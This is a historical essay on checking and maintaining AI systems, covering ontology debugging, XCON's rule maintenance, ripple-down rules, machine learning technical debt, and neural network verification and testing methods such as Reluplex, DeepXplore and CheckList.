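An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines classes of things and the relations between them. Ontologies were a recurring theme in Oslo, where Trevor Bench-Capon of Liverpool presented a tool called PRONTO. It generated test cases from an ontology and ran them on a knowledge base. If a test failed, an expert helped decide whether to change the ontology or the knowledge base.

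Ontologies can also contain faults of their own. The statements in an ontology are its axioms, and a program called a reasoner works out what follows from them. Preece's example of a conflict makes a small ontology:

1. Every teaching assistant is a member of staff.
2. Every teaching assistant is a student.
3. Nobody is both a member of staff and a student.
4. Every member of staff has an office.

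The reasoner tests the class of teaching assistants by adding an imaginary member and applying the axioms. This person must be staff by axiom 1 and a student by axiom 2, but axiom 3 forbids anyone from being both. The class can therefore have no members, and logicians call it unsatisfiable. Where the axioms leave a choice, the reasoner tries each possibility, and the class is unsatisfiable only if every one leads to a contradiction.

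A tool can then find the axioms responsible by removing them one at a time. Without axiom 1, 2 or 3, the class can have members, so the tool restores each of these. Without axiom 4, the contradiction remains, so the tool leaves it out. The remaining axioms form a minimal set that causes the contradiction, and removing any one of them resolves it. An ontology may contain several such sets, so the tool deletes one of these axioms from the ontology and searches again.

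Ontology debugging closely resembles conflict detection in rule bases. KB-Reducer kept the rules fixed and looked for minimal sets of inputs that led to a contradiction, while an ontology tool keeps the class fixed and looks for minimal sets of axioms that make it contradictory. Checking an ontology is easier in one respect, because the reasoner normally tests only named classes, while KB-Reducer had to consider every permitted combination of inputs.

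The test for unsatisfiable classes came not from expert-system checking but from description logic, a branch of knowledge representation that grew out of work on semantic networks in the 1970s and 1980s. In 2003 Stefan Schlobach and Ronald Cornet, working on a medical terminology for intensive care, coined the term "axiom pinpointing" for tracing the axioms that make a class unsatisfiable. A common way to find all the minimal sets of such axioms uses Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty devices. Reiter had also worked with de Kleer on the theory behind the truth maintenance system from which Ginsberg took KB-Reducer's labels, so axiom pinpointing and KB-Reducer's labelling are probably best regarded as related techniques.

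Frank van Harmelen also connected the two fields. He had edited EUROVAV proceedings, and in 2007 he co-wrote a paper on debugging terminologies with Schlobach, Cornet and Zhisheng Huang. He brought experience of the older field, but the logical methods already existed.

### Faults that a reasoner accepts

An ontology can be wrong without containing a contradiction. For example, a designer who knows that a shop's customers are people and companies might make "person" a subclass of "customer". A reasoner will accept this and conclude that every person is a customer. OntoClean, a method that Nicola Guarino and Christopher Welty developed around 2000, uses ideas from philosophy to catch the mistake. The designer marks whether each class is essential to its members. Being a person is essential, but being a customer is not, because a person can stop being a customer. OntoClean doesn't allow a class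 that members can leave to have a subclass that they can't leave. The check is mechanical once the classes are marked, but people have to do the marking and may disagree about it.

Missing information is a separate difficulty because description logic treats anything unstated as unknown. If an ontology requires every patient to have a date of birth, a record without one is not an error, and the reasoner infers that the date exists but has not been entered. This suits incomplete sources on the web but not a hospital database. In 2017 the World Wide Web Consortium published SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, which lets a developer require exactly one date of birth in each record and get a list of records with none or more than one. The consortium began publishing drafts of version 1.2 in 2025. SHACL grew out of work on web data and database constraints, but it would have caught the soybean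 plants that had a canker color and no canker.

These methods can handle large vocabularies such as SNOMED CT, which has more than 350,000 concepts for medical records. SNOMED CT uses a deliberately simple description logic, so a reasoner can arrange all the concepts into a hierarchy in seconds. In the version that researchers studied in the 2000s, the logic could not express that two classes exclude each other. No class could therefore be unsatisfiable, and errors appeared as concepts in the wrong place in the hierarchy.

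In 2007 Franz Baader, Rafael Peñaloza and Boontawee Suntisrivaraporn discussed one such error in SNOMED CT, which classified the amputation of a finger as a kind of amputation of an arm. SNOMED CT placed the finger under a class that covered the arm and all its parts so that an injury to a finger would correctly count as an injury to the arm, but the same inference is wrong for amputations. Somebody with medical knowledge had to notice the error, but pinpointing could then narrow hundreds of thousands of axioms down to the few that produced it. SNOMED International, which maintains the vocabulary, still uses a reasoner to build the hierarchy.

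### Why machine learning took little notice

None of this work would have improved a benchmark score, and each of these communities had its own customers and meetings. DMN researchers published at conferences on business processes and rules, and ontology researchers at conferences on knowledge representation and the web.

The rules also differ in where they come from. A rule in MYCIN could be wrong about bacteria, so its developers had to test it against cases. A bank's lending rule is correct largely because the bank has adopted it, and a benefits rule largely because a legislature has. Contradictions and gaps are a large share of what can go wrong with such rules, which helps explain why the old checks survived here. Machine learning is most useful where nobody can specify the answer in advance, so its researchers had little reason to look for methods among people who write rules of this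 kind.

When the two fields met, they mostly used each other's products without exchanging methods. Calvanese and colleagues trained decision trees only to get large tables to check. DMN now works with ONNX, a file format for neural networks and other learned models, so a bank can feed a network's risk score into a decision table. A checker can establish that every possible score leads to exactly one decision, but it can't establish whether an applicant deserves that score.

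## Maintenance costs, from XCON to machine learning systems

A checker's report on a rule base is valid only until someone changes the rules, and by 1987 developers were changing about half the rules in XCON every year. XCON, first called R1, had configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation since January 1980. Digital's staff and their university partners wrote an unusual amount about maintaining it. In 2014 and 2015, Google engineers described many of the same difficulties with machine learning.

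### From prototype to factory

Digital let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. For each order, a technical editor had to work out whether anything was missing and where each part would go. Three attempts to automate the job had failed by December 1978, when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University offered to build a prototype. John McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years* (1981) that the prototype took three person-months to build, had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. He guessed it had half the knowledge it needed. By September 1979 it had 750 rules, because special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

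McDermott had promised Digital a program that would get at least 75 percent of orders right and would be easy to correct when it got one wrong. Digital ran the acceptance test on 50 orders in October and November 1979, with six experts (12 in Rushby's later account). They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest.

The experts found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that the human configurers never worked out. If each mistake was in a different order, R1 got 38 of the 50 orders right, or 76 percent. By Hoeffding's inequality, 50 random cases leave a margin of error of 19 percentage points. The developers also corrected R1 after every ten orders. The test therefore could not show whether R1 would be right 60 percent of the time or 90 percent.

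People at Digital expected R1 to configure 90 percent of orders correctly, but between May and December 1980 the factories reported problems with about 40 percent. Only some of these problems were faults in R1. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component descriptions in the database, wrong rules, missing rules, data entry errors, and misunderstandings by the person making the report. If each order had only one problem, the rules were at fault in about 16 percent of orders and the database in another 8 percent. R1 was doing roughly as well as McDermott had promised, but much worse than its users had hoped.

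In July 1980 a factory manager complained about something R1 was designed to do. When an order lacked a necessary part, R1 added it, which was one of the main reasons for building the program. But the factory did not add parts without asking the customer. While it waited for an answer, it assembled what it could, and a diagram of the completed system did not show how to do that. About 20 percent of orders were incomplete. The developers made R1 configure each of these a second time, leaving out any component whose prerequisites were missing. In Boehm's terms, they had built the system right but had not built the right system. Six experts had checked the diagrams for correctness without noticing the problem.

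### From 250 rules to 6,200

Digital set up a group of 12 people to take over the program. It had a manager, three people who collected component data, five who maintained and extended the rules, and three who worked on getting information to and from R1's users. Those who worked on the rules each needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5, the language of the rules. In *R1 And Beyond*, a 1983 talk, Stephen Polit of Digital says the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could manage alone. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. It clearly was for XCON, which took less than one person-year to get through its acceptance test and, as Bobrow and colleagues estimated, more than 50 person-years to turn into the 1986 version.

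The best evidence of XCON's later size is the abstract of Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned online history from kube-dojo, gives figures for the early 1980s from a 1984 paper by Bachant and McDermott.

| Date | Rules (approximate) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
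| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Polit |
| 1982 | 2,000 | kube-dojo |
| About 1983 | 2,500 | Polit |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | kube-dojo |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The figure for 1986 was probably out of date when it appeared, because the rule base is unlikely to have grown by three-quarters in a year. The database grew too, from 420 component descriptions in 1979 to about 5,500 in late 1983. If half of 6,200 rules changed in a year, the developers were changing about 12 every working day.

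Much of this work expanded what the program could do rather than repairing it. Bobrow and colleagues classified the first 2,500 or so rules that developers added to the original 750. About half extended the program's scope, with about 35 percent for new types of computer and 15 percent for new tasks, such as planning where cabinets would stand in the customer's room. Slightly under 40 percent made major refinements to the program's existing knowledge, and 10 percent made minor improvements to its output.

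### How one rule could affect another

Rules were attractive because a developer could add one without changing the others, and in one sense this was true of R1. McDermott reports that the second pass for incomplete orders, and another large addition for customers with special requirements, needed almost no changes to existing rules. But adding rules can change the effect of an existing rule even if nobody edits it.

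OPS5 compared every rule with the working memory, which held the order and the configuration so far. If several rules matched, the engine had to choose one, and R1 relied heavily on a policy of preferring the more specific rule. Suppose one rule puts a disk controller in the next free slot. A developer adds a second rule for orders that also include a tape drive, which puts the disk controller in the same slot and reserves the one beside it. The second rule has all the conditions of the first plus one more, so the engine chooses it instead on these orders. This leaves one less slot for everything else. On a large order, the last module may not fit, so a third rule adds another box and a fourth adds a cable to connect it. The developer has changed the customer's hardware through two rules that the developer may never have read.

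R1 also had unnecessary rules. In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues spent four person-months rewriting the program in OPS5, which reduced it from 750 rules to 500 even though they added some new abilities. The team eliminated about 150 of the old rules by removing redundancy, replacing groups of special rules with general ones and simplifying how R1 did things. McDermott concluded that developers had to build such a program piece by piece, which made it convoluted, and that they would probably have to rewrite R1 again.

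The checking tools of the late 1980s might have found some of the redundant rules, but they were poorly suited to the disk controller problem because R1's rules were instructions rather than statements of fact. A regression test on old orders would have been more useful, provided one of those orders had a tape drive and a nearly full box.

Bottaci (1985), in a doctoral thesis at Brunel University, had tested the claim that rules are convenient to modify. He found that the claim held only if the knowledge was suitably organized, and that suitably organized knowledge in other forms was just as easy to extend. On this view, Digital could keep its rules but needed to organize them better.

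### The RIME redesign

Digital developed a new rule language called RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit") and began writing XCON's successor in it. In the old program, a rule's conditions mixed facts about hardware with conditions that only controlled when the rule applied, and maintainers had to work out which were which. RIME divided the task into named subtasks and gave each rule a declared role within one, such as proposing a next step, rejecting a proposal, choosing between proposals or carrying one out.

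If a maintainer wants R1 to stop using a certain cabinet, under RIME they can look among the rules that propose or reject cabinets. A new rejection rule does not have to be more specific than the old proposal rules to override them. In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor wrote that developers of large rule bases usually did not specify what each rule was for, which made the rules hard to understand and change. A rule's declared role under RIME is a small specification of this kind, although it does not show whether the cabinet is the right one.

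Soloway and colleagues found XCON's performance satisfactory, but the program was becoming harder to change. They assessed the *potential* of the RIME version, which Digital was still writing. Their assessment could show whether the new rules had a clearer structure, but not whether maintenance would cost less over several years.

### Whether XCON failed

XCON's maintenance was so expensive that the program has a reputation as a warning about expert systems, but Bobrow and colleagues judged the high cost well worth it. By 1986 XCON was configuring more than 97 percent of the orders for VAX-11 computers, as well as the more complicated PDP-11 family. Digital's customers paid once their machines were working, so a missing cable could delay payment for a whole system. Digital estimated that XCON saved it about $40 million a year, a figure textbooks often repeat. The company may have overestimated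 the savings, but the figure would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the maintenance not to have been worth paying for.

The prediction about the cost of rules was wrong. According to Bobrow and colleagues, Digital almost canceled the XCON project three times, largely because the word "expert" had led people to expect a finished product. Much of the expense also came from Digital's business. The company kept introducing new components, and it had to explain how to configure them to its technical editors before XCON and encode the same information in rules afterward.

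A stable subject would not have ended the maintenance work either. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, cites a project in which Paul Compton and colleagues always found one more important change to make. Menzies concluded that knowledge engineers should expect their knowledge bases to be wrong and put more effort into maintaining them. He also pointed out that if maintenance tools use knowledge of their own, somebody has to maintain that knowledge too.

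### Ripple-down rules

Compton's project was an expert system in Sydney that interpreted thyroid tests. He and Bob Jansen concluded from it that experts, when asked for a rule, justify their conclusions rather than report how they reached them. The justification depends on which alternatives the expert has in mind, so a rule that is correct in that context may be wrong outside it. Compton and Jansen therefore proposed ripple-down rules, which record the context along with the rule.

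An invented example from computer configuration shows the procedure:

1. Order 1 has a disk drive, and the expert writes rule A: if there is a disk drive, use a short cable. The program stores order 1 with the rule.
2. Order 2 has its disk drive in a second cabinet, and also includes a printer. Rule A gives it a short cable, which is wrong, and the expert says it should be a long one.
3. The program lists the differences between order 2 and order 1, namely the second cabinet and the printer. The expert picks the cabinet.
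4. This becomes rule B, an exception to rule A: if the drive is in a second cabinet, use a long cable. The program stores order 2 with it.

The engine checks rule B only when rule A has applied. If B's condition is true, B's answer replaces A's, unless an exception to B also applies. Nobody edits or deletes rule A. An order without a disk drive never reaches rule B, so adding B cannot affect it. An order with its drive in the first cabinet still gets a short cable. The expert also cannot write an exception that changes the answer for order 1, because the program accepts only a condition that distinguishes the two orders.

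This does not protect every earlier order. In one of them, the drive may have been in a second cabinet right beside the first, so that the short cable was correct. The basic method would miss such an order because it compares the new case only with the one stored with the rule that gave the wrong answer. A developer who keeps all past cases can rerun those that reach rule A. An expert may also have to enter the same exception in several branches. The original method gave only one answer per case, which suits the interpretation of a blood test better than an order with 90 components, but later versions allowed several.

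Pathologists at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney used the method for PEIRS, which grew to about 2,000 rules while in routine use. A pathologist added the rules without a knowledge engineer. PEIRS shows that a rule base can grow large without the maintainer having to understand all of it, but its task was narrower than XCON's, so it does not prove that Digital could have done the same.

### Technical debt in machine learning

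Technical debt is programmers' term for the later work created by shortcuts and hidden dependencies. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google applied it to machine learning models in *Machine Learning: The High-Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (2014) and *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They argued that these models are quick to build but difficult and expensive to maintain. Both papers draw on experience at Google and do not measure maintenance costs.

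The first problem they describe is entanglement, which they sum up as "changing anything changes everything". Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants by adding twice their income to their savings. The bank then gets more accurate savings figures for some applicants and retrains the model. Savings are now a better predictor than before, and the new formula is 1.2 times income plus 2.1 times savings. Every applicant's score may change, including those whose savings figures were right all along.

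Developers can make this worse by correcting one model with another. If a model is slightly wrong for small businesses, they can quickly train a second model to adjust its scores for those businesses. But when someone improves the first model, the adjustments no longer fit, and the combined result may get worse. Sculley and colleagues call this a correction cascade. Like a ripple-down rule, it attaches an exception to an earlier answer. In Compton and Jansen's method, the exception stays valid because nobody changes the rule above it, whereas developers often retrain models.

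Other problems arise outside the model. An undeclared consumer is a program that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the model's developers, who then cannot tell what a change will affect. A data dependency exists when a model relies on an input that someone else controls. Compilers and similar tools can list which parts of a program depend on one another, but few tools did this for data. A model might, for example, keep using an obsolete product code until somebody deletes it. Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed version of an unstable input until the developers have tested the new one, and regularly removing each input in turn to see whether the model needs it.

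In a feedback loop, a model influences the data that will later be used to train it. If the bank refuses everyone with low savings, it never learns which of them would have repaid, and the next model's training data contains no evidence that the refusals were wrong.

### How much of this XCON's maintainers would have recognized

| Problem in machine learning | Nearest equivalent in XCON | Match |
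|---|---|---|
| Entanglement | A new rule displaces an old one and changes what later rules find in working memory | Close |
| Data dependencies | Wrong or outdated component descriptions | Close |
| Inputs nobody needs | Redundant rules, which the 1980 rewrite removed | Partial |
| Undeclared consumers | Factories and a sales program used the output, but Digital knew about them | Weak |
| Drifting data | New products and larger orders | Partial |
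| Feedback loops | The factory adapted to XCON's style of configuration | Weak |

Entanglement differs in how far a change can spread and how easily someone can trace it. XCON's maintainers could follow the sequence of rules that had produced a bad configuration and find the rule responsible. In the bank's model, no single number is responsible for an applicant's new score, and a neural network may have millions of such numbers. However, a developer can retrain a model overnight, while McDermott's team at Carnegie Mellon needed four person-months to rewrite 750 rules.

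Digital's database was as much of a burden as its rules. The company had no single source for all the component descriptions when the project began, so compiling them took about three person-months, as long as writing the prototype. Checking only the rules would have missed a fifth of the problems the factories later reported. Edwards had a similar experience with the soybean data, where the worst faults were in the test cases.

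Drift also occurred at Digital. By June 1980 the average order had many more components than during the acceptance test, and R1's processing time per order had risen from 2.5 to 4 minutes. But Digital decided when to introduce a new component and could tell the maintainers in advance. A bank gets no such warning when borrowers start to behave differently. Its learned model will keep giving answers as before, and the model's accuracy may fall for months before enough loans have gone bad for the bank to notice.

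The feedback loop is the clearest difference between machine learning systems and XCON. Bobrow and colleagues mention that XCON configured orders more consistently than people did, which let Digital adjust its factory to suit those configurations. XCON thus changed its surroundings, but its rules did not change in response until a person rewrote them. With automatic retraining, a machine learning system can change in response to its own effects without a person revising it.

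The 2015 paper cites books on refactoring and bad software design, and papers on online advertising and large-scale training, but nothing on XCON or any other expert system. This omission and the resemblance between the two sets of problems suggest that machine learning had lost this knowledge and was working it out again. It is at least as likely that Google's engineers had learned to expect such problems from any large program, since ordinary programs also have hidden dependencies and unused code. Sculley and colleagues took the idea of technical debt from software engineering, where Ward Cunningham had introduced it in 1992.

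They would not have found many solutions in the XCON papers either. RIME's declared roles would not help with a machine learning model, because nobody wrote its individual parameters for a particular purpose. Digital's method of sorting reported problems into faults of data, knowledge, input and user would have transferred more easily, since it works for any program. So would the practice of storing the case that prompted each correction and making sure that later corrections do not undo earlier ones.

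The maintenance problem has returned in programs built on language models, in a form closer to XCON's, because developers again write instructions in words. Aljohani and Do, in *PromptDebt* (2025), searched the code of such programs for comments in which programmers admitted to shortcuts, and found that the wording of prompts was the main source of technical debt specific to language models. Developers may also depend on behavior that no instruction mentions, and Yang and colleagues found that a new version of the model is more likely to break this behavior than behavior the instructions specify. Sculley and colleagues advised keeping old versions of unstable inputs, but developers can keep using an old model only until the company that runs it withdraws it.

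## Verification and validation rebuilt for learned models since 2000

In the early 2000s, NASA was developing neural-network flight controls to keep a modified F-15 fighter controllable after damage such as a jammed flap. Some versions kept learning during flight, so a test on the ground could not show how the controls would behave an hour later. NASA's software-verification center in West Virginia paid for a guide to checking such networks, edited by Brian Taylor and published as a book in 2006. Batarseh and colleagues quote Taylor's warning that errors "may manifest themselves because of autonomous changes".

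### Menzies and Pecheur's survey

*Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Menzies and Pecheur (2004; in print 2005), was the most deliberate attempt to connect expert-system verification and validation with the new problem of checking learned models. Menzies had worked on testing knowledge bases, and Pecheur was checking spacecraft software at NASA. They argued that developers already had "enough alternative readily-available methods" to verify and validate AI.

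Their main example was Remote Agent, an AI program that ran the Deep Space One probe in 1999, 60 million miles from Earth. Despite about 610 tests before launch, the program froze in flight because two of its parts deadlocked. In 1997 a NASA team had checked part of Remote Agent with a model checker, a tool that explores every state a program can reach, and had found five timing errors. One was exactly the same kind of error as the one that later caused the deadlock, which was in a part the team had not checked. The checking took less than a week, but the team first needed about a month and a half of work to write a simplified model of the program by hand.

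This could take less work when an AI program's knowledge was already explicit. For Livingstone, a NASA program that diagnosed faults in spacecraft, Pecheur and Reid Simmons wrote a translator that turned its models into input for a model checker. One model had about 10^50 possible states, and the checker still finished in under a minute. Two other researchers, Feather and Smith, loaded Remote Agent's plans into a database and turned each planning constraint into a query that found any plan that broke it. Rushby's check on aircraft-loading plans had worked the same way.

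The survey also repeats results from five real expert systems that Preece and Shinghal checked in 1992. Only 14 of 73 warnings about subsumed rules pointed to real errors, compared with 33 of 75 about missing rules and 20 of 24 about circularity. The circularity warnings all came from one system.

For programs that learn, Menzies and Pecheur recommended testing on unseen data, plotting accuracy against the amount of training data, and checking whether repeated training gives the same result and whether a person can read that result. They also recommended putting an anomaly detector in front of the model to catch unfamiliar inputs. A group that included Menzies trained such a detector on data from a flight simulator. The detector rated most of the data from one simulated failure as similar to its training data, and much of the data from another as very different. In the second case, the system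 might hand control back to the pilot.

"Enough" was a fair description for planners and diagnostic programs. But these methods could show only that a neural network was learning quickly or had received unfamiliar input, not what it would do next.

### Proofs about a collision-avoidance network

That required a way to reason about the network itself. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive (on) or zero if it is not (off). If every unit's state is fixed, the network becomes a set of linear equations, which the simplex method, a standard technique from the 1940s, can handle efficiently. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations of states, too many to check one by one.

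Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a program that avoids considering most of them. To prove a property, it searches for an input that breaks it. Take an invented network with one input *x*, between 0 and 1, and two units:

*a* = max(0, *x*)

*b* = max(0, 1 − 2*x*)

The output is *a* + *b*, and the property is that it never exceeds 1. Since *x* is never negative, *a* always equals *x*, and the program can ignore the case in which that unit is off. The other unit could be in either state:

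- If *b* is on, the output is *x* + 1 − 2*x* = 1 − *x*, which exceeds 1 only if *x* is negative.
- If *b* is off, the output is *x*, which exceeds 1 only if *x* does.

Neither can happen, so the property holds for every permitted input, including those nobody would test. Reluplex delays such splits. It lets a unit's value be temporarily wrong, tries to correct it, and considers the unit's two states separately only after five corrections.

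Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system that Goodloe used as an example. The original version looked up advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Engineers had replaced the table with 45 networks of 300 units each, which together took up less than three megabytes. Each network took in the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft and scored five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Developers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out bad advice between the tested points.

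| Property, simplified | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" gets a score within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
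| Six properties of consistent advice in a particular region | 1 for each | Four proved, one false, one with no answer in time |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing. The 35 failures in the second row were acceptable because the networks tended strongly to repeat their previous advice. As with Preece's anomalies, a person had to decide whether the program or the stated property was wrong. The false property in the last row exposed a real disagreement between the network and the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

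These properties are minimum requirements in Rushby's sense. A program that calculates an aircraft's balance checks each loading plan after it is made and can ignore how the planner works, while Reluplex checks all inputs in advance but needs full access to the network. Reluplex also rounds its arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues could not guarantee that its proofs were sound. They also did not prove that an aircraft following the network's advice would avoid a collision, which depends on how both aircraft move.

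A more serious limit is that someone has to be able to describe the relevant inputs. "Directly ahead" is a range of angles, but nobody can write down the ranges of pixel values that make up all pictures of a pedestrian. For images, researchers therefore usually prove local robustness, meaning that no change below a given size to one particular input alters the answer. Katz and colleagues also tested this on five inputs to an ACAS Xu network. For one of them, Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advice, and proved that no change of up to 0.025 would. Such a proof covers only inputs close to that one, and the network's answer may be wrong for all of them.

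Like KB-Reducer, Reluplex searches for permitted inputs that lead to a forbidden result, and it relies on real cases being much easier than the worst case. Katz and colleagues probably developed it independently of KB-Reducer, since they built on linear programming and on solvers for logic and arithmetic.

Reluplex's developers replaced it in 2019 with a tool called Marabou, and an annual competition for such tools began in 2020. A rival, α,β-CROWN, won every year from 2021 to 2024 by using graphics cards to calculate upper and lower limits for each unit in a network. The competition has included image classifiers with millions of parameters, though many of its problems still concern small changes to particular images. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which applies the Reluplex approach to the convolutional networks used for images, still cites ACAS Xu as evidence that the technique could work on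 real networks. The tools can handle far larger networks than in 2017, but people have not improved as much at specifying what those networks must do.

### Neuron coverage

Without a list of properties to prove, testers needed another way to judge whether they had tested enough. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) notes that the idea came from code coverage in ordinary software. Code coverage itself was useless here because, in most of the systems Pei and colleagues examined, a single random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10 percent of the units.

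DeepXplore can also find mistakes without anyone labeling the test cases. It starts with several networks trained for the same task and a picture on which they agree. It then calculates how small changes to the picture would affect the networks, and repeatedly changes the picture to make one network disagree with the others and to activate units not yet activated. Users can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as different lighting. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left, but when the same scene was made slightly darker, it turned right into a guardrail.

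Pei and colleagues found thousands of such errors in 15 networks with a total of 132,057 units, at about one a second on a laptop. The generated tests achieved about 34 percent higher neuron coverage than the same number of random tests. Retraining the networks on the generated tests raised accuracy by up to 3 percent. Like Rushby's comparison of an expert system with a simple formula, DeepXplore misses any mistake that all the compared programs share.

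*RobOT* (2021) reports that most work on testing deep networks used neuron coverage or a variant of it, despite earlier evidence against the measure. In 2019, Zenan Li and colleagues argued that DeepXplore and similar tools found errors because they searched for inputs that fool networks, and that high coverage contributed little. In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that deliberately increasing coverage produced test sets that detected fewer defects and contained less natural images. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) also reports doubts about coverage as a goal, although its own framework still chooses tests by the units they excite.

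Neuron coverage is the nearest equivalent of rule coverage, which counts the rules a test triggers. A person can read a rule's conditions, so if no test triggers the rule about patients with recent radiation, the tester knows to add such a patient. An inactive unit doesn't show the tester what case to add, and whether it counts as inactive depends on the threshold. Rule coverage was also a weak standard, and someone who knew how it failed on the ONCOCIN dose table would have had reason to distrust a coverage target for networks before running any experiments.

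### Scores and checklists for developers

Google's ML Test Score, which Eric Breck, D. Sculley and three colleagues published in 2017, lists 28 checks that a team should run on a machine-learning system, seven each for data, the model, the surrounding software and monitoring. A team earns half a point for a check it performs by hand and documents, and a full point for one that runs automatically. The final score is the lowest of the four totals, so a team that has done none of the monitoring checks scores zero, even with full marks in the other three areas.

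Several of the ML Test Score's checks have older counterparts. For one, developers declare what values each input should have, much as users of EVA declared constraints. For another, they test whether a simpler model would do as well, which is why Rushby compared expert systems with a weighted sum. The full list is closest to SAIC's packages of techniques for nuclear software. But SAIC made the checks stricter for riskier systems, while the ML Test Score applies the same 28 checks to a film recommender and a medical program.

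CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, tests language software for particular abilities. For a program that judges whether a review is favorable, it has three kinds of test:

1. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. "The food was not good" must come out as unfavorable.
2. An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing Chicago with Dallas.
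3. A directional test makes a change whose effect should go one way. Adding "I was very disappointed" must not make the review more favorable.

With CheckList, testers write templates that the software fills in to produce hundreds of test sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues used it and found high failure rates in commercial programs and in research models that did well on benchmarks. In a small user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

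CheckList's second and third kinds of test apply O'Keefe and O'Leary's method of changing one input at a time to sentences. The first kind is weaker than the minimum requirement it sounds like, because CheckList reports the percentage of sentences that fail and someone still has to decide whether 5 percent is tolerable. A program that passes on every sentence tested may also fail on the next one.

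### Safety cases and aviation

Test results are still only evidence, and someone has to argue that they are sufficient. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) sorts the available methods by stage, from collecting data to running the finished system. It identifies many ways to test a model, but too few ways to turn its requirements into tests or provable properties. Calinescu and Paterson then worked with colleagues at the University of York on AMLAS, a method for building a safety case, published in 2021. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

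AMLAS takes developers through six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. For a car that must stop for pedestrians, the developers might require its camera software to detect anyone within 40 meters, with a stated limit on misses. They would then have to show that the data include people at night and people in wheelchairs, that the test cases were not used in training, and that the car can cope when the software misses someone.

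SAIC's guidelines prescribed techniques, whereas under AMLAS developers mostly choose their own and justify the choice. This suits a field whose techniques change quickly, but developers can complete every stage with a weak argument. Voas's complaint in Oslo about certificates that rest on developers' promises applies here too, unless an independent reviewer challenges the argument.

Neural networks are difficult to fit into aviation's strict verification practices. DO-178C, the 2011 standard for airborne software, expects developers to trace code to requirements and, for the most critical software, to measure how thoroughly tests exercise each decision in the code. Pei and colleagues showed that one random input can run all the code of a neural network, so running all the code is little evidence that the network has been tested thoroughly. In 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency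 (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean proposed an alternative called learning assurance, which extends the checks to the training data, the training process and the evidence that the model generalizes.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE began work on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft in 2019. EASA published guidance on machine learning in 2021 and expanded it in 2024 to cover systems that assist a person or work alongside one. In November 2025 it proposed more formal specifications. Going into 2026, regulators relied on a documented process and extensive testing, with formal proof as one possible kind of evidence.

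### What the new literature cites

Reference lists are one measure of how much expert-system verification and validation carried over to work on learned models. The table gives the number of cited works from before 2000 whose titles concern checking, evaluating or repairing expert systems. It includes *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), the largest survey of the testing literature, which covers 144 papers.

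| Work | References | On checking expert systems, before 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Menzies and Pecheur | 147 | 23 |
| Katz and colleagues | 34 | 0 |
| Ashmore and colleagues | 184 | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 292 | 0 |

Counting titles can miss a textbook that discusses the older work, and a paper about solving equations had little reason to cite rule checkers. The zeros for the two surveys mean more, because both surveys discuss requirements, the choice of test cases and monitoring, which the older field also studied.

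The surveys did cite older work. Ashmore and colleagues cite sixteen works from before 2000, including a 1996 paper on finding inconsistencies in the requirements for ordinary software. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1981 paper on testing programs when nobody knows the right answer. They also cite Voas and Menzies, though not for anything about expert systems. These authors looked for methods in software engineering, which had many to offer.

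Neither survey cites Menzies and Pecheur's article or Taylor's book either. This omission fits better with a break between research communities than with a difference between rules and learned models, since Taylor's book was about neural networks. Zhang and colleagues found that 85 percent of the papers on testing machine learning had appeared since 2016, so most of the field was very young.

The break with expert-system work left some useful precedents unused. Zhang and colleagues write that, as far as they know, requirements analysis "remains absent" from the literature on testing machine learning. Rushby's division of requirements into desired and minimum ones would have been a place to start. Ashmore and colleagues write that updating a model with data from its own operation has "no clear software engineering counterpart". Digital's staff had spent years changing XCON's knowledge while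 factories depended on it, and ripple-down rules protected stored cases from later corrections. Both dealt with what an update must leave unchanged, though neither would have shown anyone how to retrain a network safely.

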